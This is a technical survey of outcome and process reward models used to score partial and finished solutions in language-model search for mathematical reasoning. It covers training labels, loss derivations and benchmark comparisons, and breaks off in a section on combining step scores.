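# Outcome and process reward models as leaf evaluators in language-model search

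## Search over language-model outputs and the scores that guide it

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. With some randomness in the sampling, it can write many different solutions to the same mathematics problem, some of them right. Search methods use this variety. The model proposes several solutions or several possible next lines, and a second program scores them to determine where the remaining computation goes. When the second program is a trained neural network, it is usually called either an outcome reward model (ORM), which normally scores a finished solution, or a process reward model (PRM), which gives a score after every step of the reasoning.

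Scoring only finished solutions has limits, because there are too many to generate them all. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps each. A bright middle school student can solve them, but if a model has five plausible ways to write each step, an eight-step problem has 5⁸, or 390,625, complete solutions. Harder problems have more steps and more options at each step, which is why *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats exhaustive exploration as infeasible and turns to methods that allocate computation selectively. These methods abandon most candidates before they are finished, so they need a way to score partial reasoning that has no answer to check yet.

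### The tree and its leaves

The generator, or policy, is the language model that writes the candidates. A step is one unit of its reasoning, typically a line. A prefix is an unfinished solution, made up of the problem and the steps written so far. A rollout is the generator's continuation of a prefix to a final answer.

All the prefixes that a generator could write for one problem form a tree, with the problem at the root and each branch adding one step. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, call the tree implicit because a search only writes out a small part of it. They use "leaf" only for a completed solution. In work on game-playing programs, a leaf is any position where the search stops looking ahead, whether or not the game is over. The term "leaf evaluator" follows this broader usage and means whatever scores a prefix where the search stops,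 such as a trained model or the average result of a handful of rollouts.

Best-of-N is the simplest search. The generator writes N complete solutions independently, the evaluator scores each one, and the system returns the solution with the highest score. Cobbe and colleagues used N = 100. The search uses the scores only after all the solutions are complete, so it never discards a promising one partway through, but it also uses compute to finish solutions that went wrong in the second line.

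Beam search scores partial solutions to decide which ones to extend. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Gao and Wang, 2023) describes a version that, with a sampling size of 20 and a beam of 5, starts by sampling 20 first steps. It keeps the 5 with the highest scores, samples 4 continuations of each, and repeats until the solutions are complete. The search never returns to a partial solution it has dropped, so if it drops all those that lead to a correct answer, it cannot recover. Hariri and colleagues note that pruning is safe only when a test establishes that no completion of the partial solution can succeed, and learned scores generally carry no such guarantee.

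Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) keeps the search tree, so unlike beam search, it can return to a branch that scored badly at first. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes its four phases. Selection moves down from the root, favouring branches with high average scores but also branches with few visits. In expansion, the generator adds new steps at the bottom of that path. Simulation estimates how good the new prefix is, with rollouts in classic MCTS and often with a trained evaluator in language-model versions. Backpropagation carries that estimate up the path and updates the average of every prefix on it.

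### Value, discount and horizon

Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, has a standard quantity for how good an unfinished situation is. The value of a prefix under a given policy is the expected sum of the rewards still to come:

$$V(\text{prefix}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-1} R_j\right]$$

Here T is the number of steps left, R_j is the reward at the j-th step from now, and the average is over the rollouts the policy would produce. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for each step of delay.

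Yu and colleagues set up mathematical reasoning with γ equal to 1, a reward of 0 at every intermediate step, and a final reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The sum of rewards is therefore either 1 or 0, and its expectation is the probability that the solution ends in a correct answer. From here on, "value" means the probability that a prefix ends in success when a stated policy continues it.

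The discount factor γ is one of the things that set a search's horizon, which is how far ahead consequences still affect which candidate it chooses. A smaller γ shortens the horizon. At γ = 0.9, a prefix with a 60% chance of success ten steps away is worth 0.6 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.23, so the search prefers a prefix with a 30% chance two steps away, which is worth 0.27. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts, and every prefix more than one step from its answer is worth nothing.

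Hariri and colleagues show that if a search commits to one prefix and returns one solution sampled from it, the best possible score for a prefix is its value under the policy that will continue it. This no longer holds when a search collects several finished solutions and chooses among them at the end, because the worth of the next solution then depends on those already collected. One more solution from a well-explored branch may add very little, however high the branch's value. Most scores in use do not take the collected solutions into account.

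### Two prefixes

Take a counting problem on which the generator has begun two solutions. Prefix A splits the count into a dozen cases, and every line of it is right. But the cases are tedious, and when the generator carries on from A it reaches the right answer only 20% of the time. Prefix B takes a shorter route and contains a slip, say 7 × 8 = 54. The generator usually recomputes that product a few lines later and corrects itself, so 60% of its rollouts from B succeed. (The problem and the percentages are illustrative.)

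Two evaluators can score prefixes A and B differently at the leaf without either making a mistake. A step checker, trained on labels for whether each step is correct, gives A a score near 1 and B a score near 0. A success predictor, trained on labels for whether the finished answer was correct, gives A about 0.2 and B about 0.6. A beam search with room for one prefix therefore keeps A if it uses the step checker and B if it uses the success predictor. B is the better choice if only the final answer matters, because it triples the chance of getting it right, but there is good reason to prefer A if the argument must not contain a false line.

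The example also shows that a search can get its horizon from two sources. One is the search depth, which is the number of steps the search generates before it consults the evaluator. Suppose the search generates three more steps from A before the step checker scores them. If the tedious cases tend to go wrong within those three steps, the errors now appear in the text, and most of A's continuations score badly. The checker scores only steps that have already been written, so it can detect these errors only after the search generates them.

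Searching deeper does not help B, at least under the usual definition of correctness. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) defines correctness on whole prefixes, so once a prefix contains an error, every extension of it also counts as erroneous. B's continuations therefore still count as wrong even after the generator corrects the error.

A search can look ahead to the end of the problem by completing several solutions, called rollouts, from each candidate step and counting how many succeed. A beam search that runs 8 rollouts for each of 20 candidates generates 160 complete solutions to choose which candidates to keep at a single step. To avoid this much computation, Yu and colleagues proposed training a model to estimate each candidate's chance of success instead.

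Their proposal relies on the other source of a horizon, the training label. The label horizon is the distance from the end of the scored prefix to the events that decided the label. For a step-correctness label on B it is zero, because the error is already in the prefix. For an outcome label it runs to the end of the solution. A search that generates a single step and then scores it with a success predictor has a search depth of one, yet its choice depends on an estimate of what happens many steps later. The predictor can make this estimate because it was trained on how solutions with similar beginnings turned out. The estimate stops at the answer, because an outcome label doesn't cover what happens after someone receives the solution.

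### What the name "process reward model" leaves open

Either evaluator in the example could go by the name PRM. The history explains how that came about.

Using a learned score to evaluate positions at the edge of a limited search is much older than language models. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the 1950s looked a few moves ahead, scored the resulting positions with a formula, and adjusted that formula from experience. MCTS began with Rémi Coulom's work on computer Go. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program of 2016, combined MCTS with a network trained to predict the winner from a position, which is a success predictor in the sense used above.

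In mathematics, this line of work starts with the verifiers that Cobbe and colleagues trained in 2021 on whether a solution reached the correct final answer. By default, these verifiers gave a score after every token, which Cobbe and colleagues compared to a value function. *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (Creswell and Shanahan, 2022) also used the term "value function", for the model that guided its beam search over reasoning steps. That model was trained on labels for the next step, which counted as correct if it followed logically and lay on the shortest path in a reference proof. These labels did not depend on how often the generator would go on to succeed, so the term "value function" can be as misleading as "PRM".

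In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used PRM to mean a process-supervised reward model, which learns from feedback on each step, in their case human labels. Later that year, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) kept the name in *Math-Shepherd* but changed the training signal. They defined the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer", had a model write eight rollouts from each step, and trained on the results. Since then, PRM has mostly meant a model that scores each step, however it was trained. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) defines a PRM more broadly, as any function that splits a solution into steps and assigns a reward to each, which makes an ORM a trivial PRM with a single step. In *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe the most common kind as predicting correctness, plausibility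 or progress.

Two papers from May 2026 define process reward models (PRMs) differently. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) train a PRM to output the probability that a step is correct, and add in a footnote that other work uses the term for models that behave like value functions. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) define the score as the probability that the final answer will be correct given the prefix. An ideal model would score A at 1 and B at 0 under the first definition, and A at 0.2 and B at 0.6 under the second. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) estimates both quantities, following A*, a classical search algorithm that adds the distance already covered to an estimate of the distance remaining.

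Even among PRMs trained on rollouts, the quantity estimated depends on the labelling rule. Wang and colleagues trained their PRM with hard estimation, which labels a step good if at least one of eight rollouts reaches the right answer. Under that rule, prefix A is labelled good with probability 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%, and prefix B with probability 99.9%. The threefold difference in their chances of success shrinks to a factor of 1.2. The hard label therefore measures neither a step's correctness nor its value.

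In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared hard rollout labels with human step labels for seven generators and found that they agreed on 61% to 67% of steps. They attribute the disagreement to sound steps that get a low label because the generator fails later, and faulty steps that get a high label because the generator corrects itself. They call this noise, on the grounds that whether a step is correct should not depend on which model continues from it.

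That description is fair for a model whose job is to find errors. The figures also overstate the gap somewhat, because a hard label from eight tries is a crude estimate of value too. But a score used for search has to depend partly on the generator. If a stronger generator completes A 90% of the time, the right prefix to keep changes from B to A, even though the text of both is the same. A step checker would have favoured A with either generator, while a success predictor trained on the weaker generator's rollouts would still choose B.

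## Evaluators trained to predict eventual success

The success predictor in the example gives prefix A a score of 0.2, although each label in its training data is either 1, if the finished solution reached the right answer, or 0, if it didn't. The predictor outputs a probability because of its training objective, and this can be proved in a few lines of algebra.

### From copied outcomes to probabilities

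Training starts from problems with known answers. The generator writes many solutions to each problem, and a program labels each solution y = 1 if its final answer matches the reference and y = 0 otherwise. The program then copies that label to every prefix of the solution. A ten-step solution with a wrong answer therefore yields ten training examples labelled 0, even if its first nine steps are sound.

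The evaluator f is a network that reads a prefix and outputs a number. Yu and colleagues train it to reduce the squared difference between that number and the copied label, summed over every solution i and every step t:

$$L = \sum_{i}\sum_{t}\left(f(S_i^{(1:t)}) - y_i\right)^2$$

Here S with the superscript (1:t) means the first t steps of solution i. The proof gathers all the terms that belong to one prefix x. Suppose n of the sampled solutions begin with x, and c of those n reached the right answer. If v is the score of x, its share of the loss is

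$$c\,(1-v)^2 + (n-c)\,v^2$$

If c of the n solutions that pass through a prefix x are correct, and the targets are 1 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones, a score of v for x gives a total squared error of nv² − 2cv + c. The derivative with respect to v is 2nv − 2c, which is zero at v = c/n, and the second derivative, 2n, is positive, so this is the minimum. The best score for x is therefore the fraction of the solutions through x that succeeded. For example, if two of ten solutions are correct, a score of 0.2 gives a total squared error of 1.6, compared with 2 for a score of 0, 2.5 for a score of 0.5 and 8 for a score of 1. As the generator writes more solutions through x, the fraction approaches the probability that a solution starting with x ends correctly, which is the value of x under that generator.

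Yu and colleagues prove this only for squared error, but it also holds for cross-entropy, which many reward models use. With cross-entropy, the loss for x is −c log v − (n − c) log(1 − v), and its derivative is also zero at c/n. The result does not hold for absolute error. The loss for x is then c(1 − v) + (n − c)v, a straight line in v, which is lowest at 0 when fewer than half of the solutions succeed and at 1 when more than half do. An evaluator trained with absolute error would give A a 0 and B a 1, and would not distinguish a 20% chance from a 2% chance.

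The proof assumes that each prefix's score can vary independently. In a real network the scores share parameters, and in a real dataset few long prefixes occur twice. When x occurs once, c/n is 0 or 1, and a network that fitted the data perfectly would memorise that solution's outcome. The method works because the network has to give similar prefixes similar scores, so each score averages over the outcomes of many of them. The quality of the estimate depends on how many solutions the generator sampled and which prefixes the network scores similarly.

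Copying the label unchanged also implements Yu and colleagues' assumptions of a discount factor of 1 and zero intermediate rewards. A prefix one step before a right answer and a prefix thirty steps before it both get a label of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the label of the more distant prefix would be 0.9²⁹, or about 0.05, and the network would learn the average of these discounted labels.

Changing only the labels changes what the network learns. To train the step checkers for their comparison, Yu and colleagues kept the same loss, training solutions and settings, but replaced the outcome copied to every step with a separate label for each step. Predicting the average label still minimizes the loss, but each label now depends only on the prefix.

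It also matters whether training includes unfinished solutions. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Reward-guided Tree Search*, trained an outcome model on complete solutions only, with a prompt that asked whether the final answer was correct. They chose outcome labels because labelling every step with rollouts would have taken too much computation. Their tree search still used rollouts. From each new step, the generator finished several solutions and the search averaged the outcome model's scores for them, so the model never had to predict success from an unfinished solution. Jiang and colleagues report that it also showed some ability to judge single steps. On 500 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, the search solved 70.8%, against 69.0% for picking the best of 100 solutions with the same outcome model. On OlympiadBench, a harder set,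 the search solved 34.3%, against 30.3%.

### Early tests

Copying a solution's final label to each of its tokens goes back to Cobbe and colleagues, who sampled 100 solutions to each of GSM8K's 7,500 training problems. They compared their usual token-level verifier with one that gives a single score at the end of the solution. The token-level verifier learned more slowly at first, since judging a partial solution is harder and noisier. But it finished ahead, and it was still improving late in training, when the solution-level verifier had already begun to overfit. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that scoring every token pushes a network to judge the reasoning throughout rather than memorise the final answer.

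"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" (Cobbe et al., 2021) trains a verifier to predict, after each token, whether the finished solution will be correct. It uses these scores only to rank finished solutions, so it doesn't show whether the scores on prefixes are accurate. Another of its results gives some reason to doubt that they are. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, which Cobbe et al. took as a sign that verifiers may rely on fairly coarse cues. Such cues can be enough to pick a winner from 100 complete solutions and still be a poor guide to which first line to keep.

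Yu and colleagues tested the prefix scores directly. Their outcome-supervised value model (OVM) adds one small layer to the generator's architecture and guides a beam search over steps. One of their two tasks was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four given numbers with the four arithmetic operations to make 24. A fine-tuned Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters solved 11% of the puzzles with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. A majority vote over 100 samples raised this only to 11.7%. Beam search with the OVM solved 78.7% with 20 candidates per step and 98.3% with 100.

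Comparing search with the 11% overstates its contribution. The same generator reached 65.3% when an ORM simply picked the best of 20 complete solutions, so most of the improvement comes from having a trained evaluator, and about 13 points come from consulting it before the solution is finished. With 100 solutions the gap falls to 3 points. On GSM8K the gap was already narrower with 20 candidates, where the Llama model scored 69.0% with search and 65.5% with the ORM. With 100 candidates, the stronger Mistral 7B scored 84.7% with both methods. The comparison also slightly favours search, because Yu and colleagues reported the best of several beam sizes, while the ORM had no such setting to tune.

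The OVM paper also reports the share of correct answers among the candidate solutions just before the final choice. On GSM8K, under 35% of ordinary samples were correct, compared with over 65% when the OVM guided the search. In the Game of 24, the share rose from about 10% to about 80%. This is better evidence than final accuracy that the scores can guide planning, because it excludes the effect of the final selection step.

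The comparison with process supervision shows most clearly what the future-looking label adds. Yu and colleagues trained one step checker on whether each step was logically correct, and another, PRM-O, on whether each step was correct and also contributed to the right answer. In the Game of 24, the correctness-only checker failed to guide the search, while the OVM started more slowly than PRM-O but caught up. Correctness is a poor guide in this game because a correct step can make 24 unreachable. From 6, 6, 6 and 6, the move 6 ÷ 6 = 1 is correct arithmetic, but it leaves 1, 6 and 6, which cannot make 24. Labels for correctness and usefulness agreed on only 56.9% of cases in this game.

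On GSM8K they agreed on 98.6%, and the advantage vanished. With 20 candidates, the share of correct solutions was 65.8% for the OVM, 65.9% for the plain step checker and 67.4% for PRM-O. Yu and colleagues argue that outcome supervision supersedes process supervision for guiding a search, but their results support the narrower claim that labels based on eventual success help when sound steps often fail to lead to the answer. When sound steps nearly always lead to the answer, the main advantage of outcome labels is that they cost less, since no one has to label the steps. Detailed labels may be worth paying for when there is little data, which is how Yu and colleagues explain PRM-O's lead.

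### Fresh rollouts, with soft or hard labels

A single copied outcome is a noisy estimate of a prefix's value. Prefix A has a true value of 0.2, but its label is either 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The network can average out this noise only by training on many similar prefixes. Alternatively, averaging the outcomes of several rollouts from the same prefix reduces the noise in the label itself. With eight rollouts, the standard deviation falls to 0.14.

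Wang and colleagues labelled their Math-Shepherd data this way. They sampled solutions from models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, keeping about 170,000 for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH. A separate model, the completer, then completed each solution eight times from every step, so a ten-step solution required 80 completions. The labels measure the completer's chances of success, which may differ from those of the generator used in a later search.

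Besides the hard label, which is 1 if any of the eight rollouts succeeds, they considered a soft label, the share that succeed. By the same algebra as before, a network trained on soft labels tends towards the success rate p, and a network trained on hard labels tends towards the chance that at least one rollout succeeds, which for eight rollouts is

$$1-(1-p)^8$$

At a true success rate of 10%, this comes to 57%, so a prefix that fails nine times out of ten is labeled "good" more often than not. The table gives the chance of a hard label of 1 for other success rates and numbers of rollouts.

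| True success rate | 4 rollouts | 8 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 8% | 47% |
| 5% | 19% | 34% | 96% |
| 10% | 34% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 30% | 76% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 94% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

More rollouts make a soft label more accurate, but they push the hard label towards 1 for any prefix from which success is possible. The hard label therefore shows whether the completer can succeed, but is a poor estimate of how likely that is.

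Wang and colleagues saw something similar when they labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With four rollouts from a 70-billion-parameter completer, the hard labels agreed with the human ones 86% of the time. With more rollouts, the hard labels agreed less often, which they attributed to false positives, while the soft labels kept moving closer to the human ones. The 86% figure has a standard error of nearly three points, so a small decline could be chance, but the table gives a reason to expect one.

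It is less clear that this hurts a search. The formula always increases with p, so a perfect evaluator trained on hard labels would rank prefixes in the same order as one trained on soft labels, and a beam search uses only the order. With an imperfect evaluator, ordinary prediction error will scramble the order of prefixes with success rates between 50% and 90%, because the hard target changes by less than half a percentage point over that range. At low success rates, hard labels spread prefixes further apart, which helps to separate those with almost no chance of success from those with a small chance.

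The order can also flip when the network can't tell some prefixes apart. Suppose that in one group of prefixes that look alike to the network, half always succeed and half never do, while in a second group every prefix succeeds 20% of the time. Soft labels average 0.5 in the first group and 0.2 in the second, but hard labels average 0.5 in the first and 0.83 in the second. A search guided by the hard-label model would therefore pick from the second group, even though prefixes in the first succeed two and a half times as often on average.

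Experiments disagree on how much the choice between hard and soft labels matters. Wang and colleagues found no substantial difference between verifiers trained on each, and used hard labels because they fit a standard language-model training pipeline. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found a clear advantage for soft labels. Its PRM classified 70.1% of steps correctly when trained on soft labels, 63.3% on hard labels, and 64.2% on comparisons between alternative next steps. However, Wang and colleagues measured how well the verifier chose among finished solutions, while Luo and colleagues measured how well it classified individual steps. Neither experiment used the scores to prune unfinished solutions, where hard labels should do the most harm because they compress the upper range of scores.

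Rollout labels beat copied outcomes in Wang and colleagues' comparison. When choosing among 256 solutions for each problem from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 generator, their PRM solved 44.5% of the 500 MATH problems and their ORM solved 40.4%. On GSM8K, the PRM solved 93.2% and the ORM 91.8%. With only 10,000 training examples, the PRM led by about four points. Part of the gap may come from the scoring method, since the PRM scored a solution by its lowest-scoring step, while the ORM gave the whole solution a single score.

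### Searching for the point where success becomes unreachable

Finding where a solution went wrong doesn't require rollouts from every step. OmegaPRM, a method from Luo and colleagues, uses binary search instead. It cuts a solution with a wrong answer in half and runs eight rollouts from the end of the first half. If any rollout succeeds, the method assumes the first half is correct and searches the second half for the error. Otherwise, it searches the first half. It keeps halving until the remaining piece is about one step long. A solution cut into 16 pieces takes four rounds and 32 rollouts, compared with 128 rollouts to check every piece.

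In one example, Luo and colleagues cut a solution after steps 4, 6 and 7 and sample rollouts from each prefix. The shares of successful rollouts are 0.25, 0.5 and 0, so the method marks step 7 as the first error. The method treats the first two prefixes as correct, but the share doubles between them because steps 5 and 6 removed some of the ways the solution could still go wrong.

OmegaPRM also stores every rollout in a tree and starts new halvings from the stored ones. It gives priority to shorter rollouts and to wrong solutions that branch off from prefixes with a high success rate, because such solutions are thought to contain mistakes the generator could have avoided. With the same computing budget, checking every step produced 200,000 labelled examples and OmegaPRM produced 15 million, a 75-fold gain that Luo and colleagues credit to the combination of halving and reusing rollouts. They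 trained on 1.5 million of the OmegaPRM examples.

Luo and colleagues state that the halving assumes the rollouts produce no false positives or negatives. For a prefix with a true success rate of 10%, all eight rollouts fail 43% of the time. If that prefix is correct, the method wrongly places the error in it and never searches the later half, which contains the error. A prefix with a slip also counts as correct if the generator repairs the slip even once. OmegaPRM finds the earliest tested prefix from which all eight rollouts failed. Those failures usually have something to do with an error, but they measure the generator's chance of succeeding from the prefix rather than whether the prefix is correct.

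Luo and colleagues define a PRM as a predictor of whether each step is correct, but for their main results they trained it on soft labels. By the derivation above, its target is therefore the value of the prefix under the generator that produced the rollouts. The tree search determines which prefixes receive a label, but each label is still the fraction of rollouts from that prefix that succeeded.

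With majority voting weighted by OmegaPRM scores, a version of Google's Gemini Pro rose from 51% to 69.4% on the 500 MATH problems. Most of that gain came from the voting, since an unweighted majority vote over 64 solutions scored 67.2%. The OmegaPRM weights added 2.2 points, or 11 problems. Weighting with a PRM trained on the published Math-Shepherd data added nothing, and one trained on PRM800K, the human step labels that Lightman and colleagues released, added 0.4 points. With Gemma 2 27B as generator, the unweighted vote scored 54.7% and OmegaPRM raised it to 58.2%. The PRMs ranked in the same order on GSM8K, which makes OmegaPRM's advantage believable, but all of these tests scored finished solutions, so they are weak evidence of how well it would guide a search.

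### Labels for each token

The fraction c/n can also be computed without new rollouts. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) do this in *Token-Supervised Value Models for Enhancing Mathematical Problem-Solving Capabilities of Large Language Models*. They sample 100 solutions to each GSM8K training problem and 25 to each MATH training problem, then look for shared openings. Suppose three solutions start with the same words and only one of them ends correctly. Every token in the shared opening gets a label of 1/3. If a wrong solution then branches off, its later tokens get 0, and the tokens that the other two still share get 1/2. Once those two diverge, the correct solution's tokens get 1 and the wrong one's get 0. Lee and colleagues call the evaluator trained on these labels a token-supervised value model (TVM).

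They argue that an ORM learns value only "implicitly and indirectly", and that explicit labels should work better. The two objectives are closer than this suggests. For n solutions through the same prefix, c of which succeed,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(v-y_i)^2 = n\left(v-\frac{c}{n}\right)^2 + \text{constant}$$

The left side is the ORM's loss, and the first term on the right is the TVM's. The constant doesn't depend on the score, so the two losses have the same gradient over the full set of solutions. A TVM can improve on an ORM only by reducing noise in the small training batches, and only on the openings that solutions share. After the last branching point, its labels are the same 0s and 1s as the ORM's.

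The TVM's measured improvement over the ORM is correspondingly modest. Lee and colleagues estimated the true value of each token in the GSM8K test set from 256 sampled solutions per problem, then measured each evaluator's typical error against those estimates. For Mistral 7B, the error was 0.281 for the ORM and 0.258 for the TVM. For a version fine-tuned on MetaMath, a collection of mathematics problems, it was 0.247 and 0.241. Some of that error is unavoidable, because when a prefix occurs in only one of the 256 solutions, its "true" value is just the outcome of that solution.

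Lee and colleagues also argue that automatic step labels teach a PRM to undervalue promising prefixes, which a tree search will then prune too early. If a step begins well and goes wrong in its last few tokens, a step label gives the whole step a 0, while token labels keep the positive value until the step goes wrong. On 256 solutions to each of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems, the TVM's rate of wrongly rejecting correct solutions was 8 to 14 percentage points lower than the PRM's, and its rate of wrongly accepting incorrect ones was within a point of the PRM's.

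This is weaker support than it looks. A beam search over steps scores a step only when it is complete, and by then a 0 for a step that ends in a mistake is accurate. That 0 can only do harm if the network generalizes it to similar steps that end well. The error rates also depend on a fixed cut-off for what counts as accepted, so an evaluator that scored every prefix slightly lower would look worse even though a beam search would keep the same prefixes.

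The accuracies under search are more convincing. They are percentages for the MetaMath version of Mistral 7B, with 256 complete solutions for best-of-N and 40 candidates per step for beam search. The process reward model (PRM) was trained on Math-Shepherd labels.

| Evaluator | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, beam search | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORM | 87.4 | 87.8 | 36.4 | 36.8 |
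| PRM | 88.6 | 86.7 | 37.3 | 36.8 |
| TVM | 89.0 | 88.7 | 37.4 | 39.3 |

The PRM scored lower with beam search than with best-of-N, and did so again on both benchmarks with Llama 3 8B as the generator. Under beam search, the TVM beat the PRM in all four cases, by 1.4 to 2.8 points. With Llama 3 8B on MATH, the PRM was better than the TVM at judging finished solutions (44.4% against 43.4%) but worse at guiding beam search (42.2% against 45.0%). Beam search used about a sixth of the computation, so some loss would be expected, but the TVM had the same budget. Both evaluators learn from whether solutions eventually succeed, so these results bear on how fine-grained the labels should be, not on whether to prefer value over correctness.

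### What came after

The accuracies above are out of date. In 2023, Yu and colleagues reported 84.7% on GSM8K as the best result for models of up to 13 billion parameters. By 2025, Lee and colleagues were getting about 90% from an 8-billion-parameter model with any of their three evaluators, which leaves little room to tell evaluators apart on that benchmark. Newer work has added harder problems. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) tests its PRM on OlympiadBench, OmniMATH and the AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, as well as on GSM8K and MATH. It uses newer generators such as Qwen3-8B and includes Math-Shepherd and PRM800K as baselines.

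Its labels still come from rollouts. The main change is that the number of rollouts now varies, starting at 6 and going up to 32. A fixed eight rollouts is too few for uncertain prefixes and more than needed for those that almost always fail. For a prefix that succeeds half the time, a soft label has a standard error of 0.20 with 6 rollouts and 0.09 with 32. For a prefix that succeeds 2% of the time, the standard error is already 0.06 with 6 rollouts.

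*MM-PRM* (2025), on problems that combine text and images, rates OmegaPRM-style tree search as a more effective source of step labels than the other two usual sources, human annotation and plain rollouts. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists OmegaPRM alongside AlphaMath, a 2024 method that needs no external step labels. Although the methods have changed, the process reward that Li and colleagues defined in May 2026 is still a value, meaning a prediction of eventual success.

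## Evaluators trained to judge whether steps are correct

A step checker learns from labels that depend only on the steps written so far, not on how the generator would continue. A person, or a language model acting as a judge, reads a solution line by line and marks where it goes wrong. If an error counts as permanent, as it does in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, finding the first faulty step is enough to label every prefix, because prefixes that end before that step are sound and those that include it are faulty.

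### Labels from people

The best-known set of human labels is PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released with their paper. A fine-tuned GPT-4 wrote about 75,000 solutions to 12,000 MATH problems, and labellers marked about 800,000 steps in them. The labellers could see the correct final answer but no worked solution. They marked a step negative if it was wrong or unreasonable, neutral if it was correct, appropriate and easy to verify, and positive if it also made progress towards the solution. In the main phase they stopped at the first negative step, so the steps after it have no labels.

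Because a step must make progress to be labelled positive, the label is slightly forward-looking, and the first phase of the project shows why this matters. Labellers judged several candidates for each next step, and the solution continued from a randomly chosen positive one, or from a neutral one if none was positive. This was in effect a search one step deep with a person as the leaf evaluator. Lightman and colleagues report that it often got stuck in endless runs of neutral steps, which were reasonable but made "frustratingly slow progress". For the second phase, which produced about 95% of the labels, they had the generator write whole solutions in advance.

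Counting neutral steps as positive when scoring solutions gave slightly better accuracy (78.2% against 77.4%). This does little harm when the solutions are complete, because an idle step doesn't matter once the answer is there. But in a search over prefixes, an evaluator that scores idle steps as highly as useful ones could get stuck in the same way the labelling project did.

The PRM solved 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems by picking one of 1,860 solutions to each. On 234 questions from recent physics, chemistry, calculus and competition exams, with 100 solutions each, the PRM solved 72.9%, an ORM 63.8% and a majority vote 61.3%. The ORM and the PRM had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also trained smaller models on identical solutions, using the large PRM to label the steps. Step labels beat outcome labels at every dataset size. They argue that most sampled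 solutions to a hard problem contain an error, so a label marking another solution as wrong adds little information, while step labels show where the error is. All of these tests ranked finished solutions, so they don't show how well the scores would work for choosing among partial solutions.

### Labels from a language-model judge

Human labels are expensive, but a language model can also label steps. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared PRMs trained on three sources of labels. The first PRM learned from 860,000 examples labelled with eight rollouts from each step, the second from the same examples labelled by a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the third from the human-labelled PRM800K. They tested the PRMs on ProcessBench, where a model must locate the first wrong step in a solution or conclude that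 there is none. The ProcessBench F1 score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on solutions with errors and the accuracy on solutions without them. They also tested how well each PRM chose the best of eight solutions, averaged over seven benchmarks.

| Source of labels | Examples | ProcessBench F1 | Best of 8, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (hard labels) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
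| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

The sources rank in opposite orders on the two tests. This would be expected if rollout labels teach a network to predict success and the other labels teach it to find errors, since each test depends more on one of those skills. The right-hand column is weak evidence, though, because its three scores span only one percentage point and are all below the 66.2% achieved by a plain majority vote over the eight solutions.

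Zhang and colleagues then combined two of the sources. For their released model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, they kept a solution only if the judge and the rollouts placed the first error at the same step. When they tested this filter on the 860,000 examples, it kept about 40%, and a PRM trained on those performed as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

This filter removes many of the cases where correctness and value differ. The judge marks prefix B faulty and the hard rollout label almost always marks it good, so the filter almost always removes its solution. It also removes prefix A's solution in the 17% of cases where all eight rollouts fail. A network trained on the remaining solutions seems to judge correctness rather than predict success. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, the 7-billion-parameter version found the wrong step in 55.2% of all faulty solutions and in 56.0%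 of the faulty solutions that still reached the right answer. A model of the same size trained on the Math-Shepherd rollout labels found it in 4.0% and 1.2%.

Label quality depends heavily on the judge. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) had people check the step labels of three language models. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, was right 96.3% of the time, while GPT-4o was right 66.8% of the time. The alternative, labelling steps with rollouts, takes a lot of compute. The team used about 23,000 GPU-hours to label nearly a million steps with eight rollouts each.

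### Product, minimum or last step

A step checker scores each step, but a search needs a single score for each candidate, so the step scores have to be combined. Lightman and colleagues multiply them. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. The other common choice is to use the lowest step score as the score for the whole solution.

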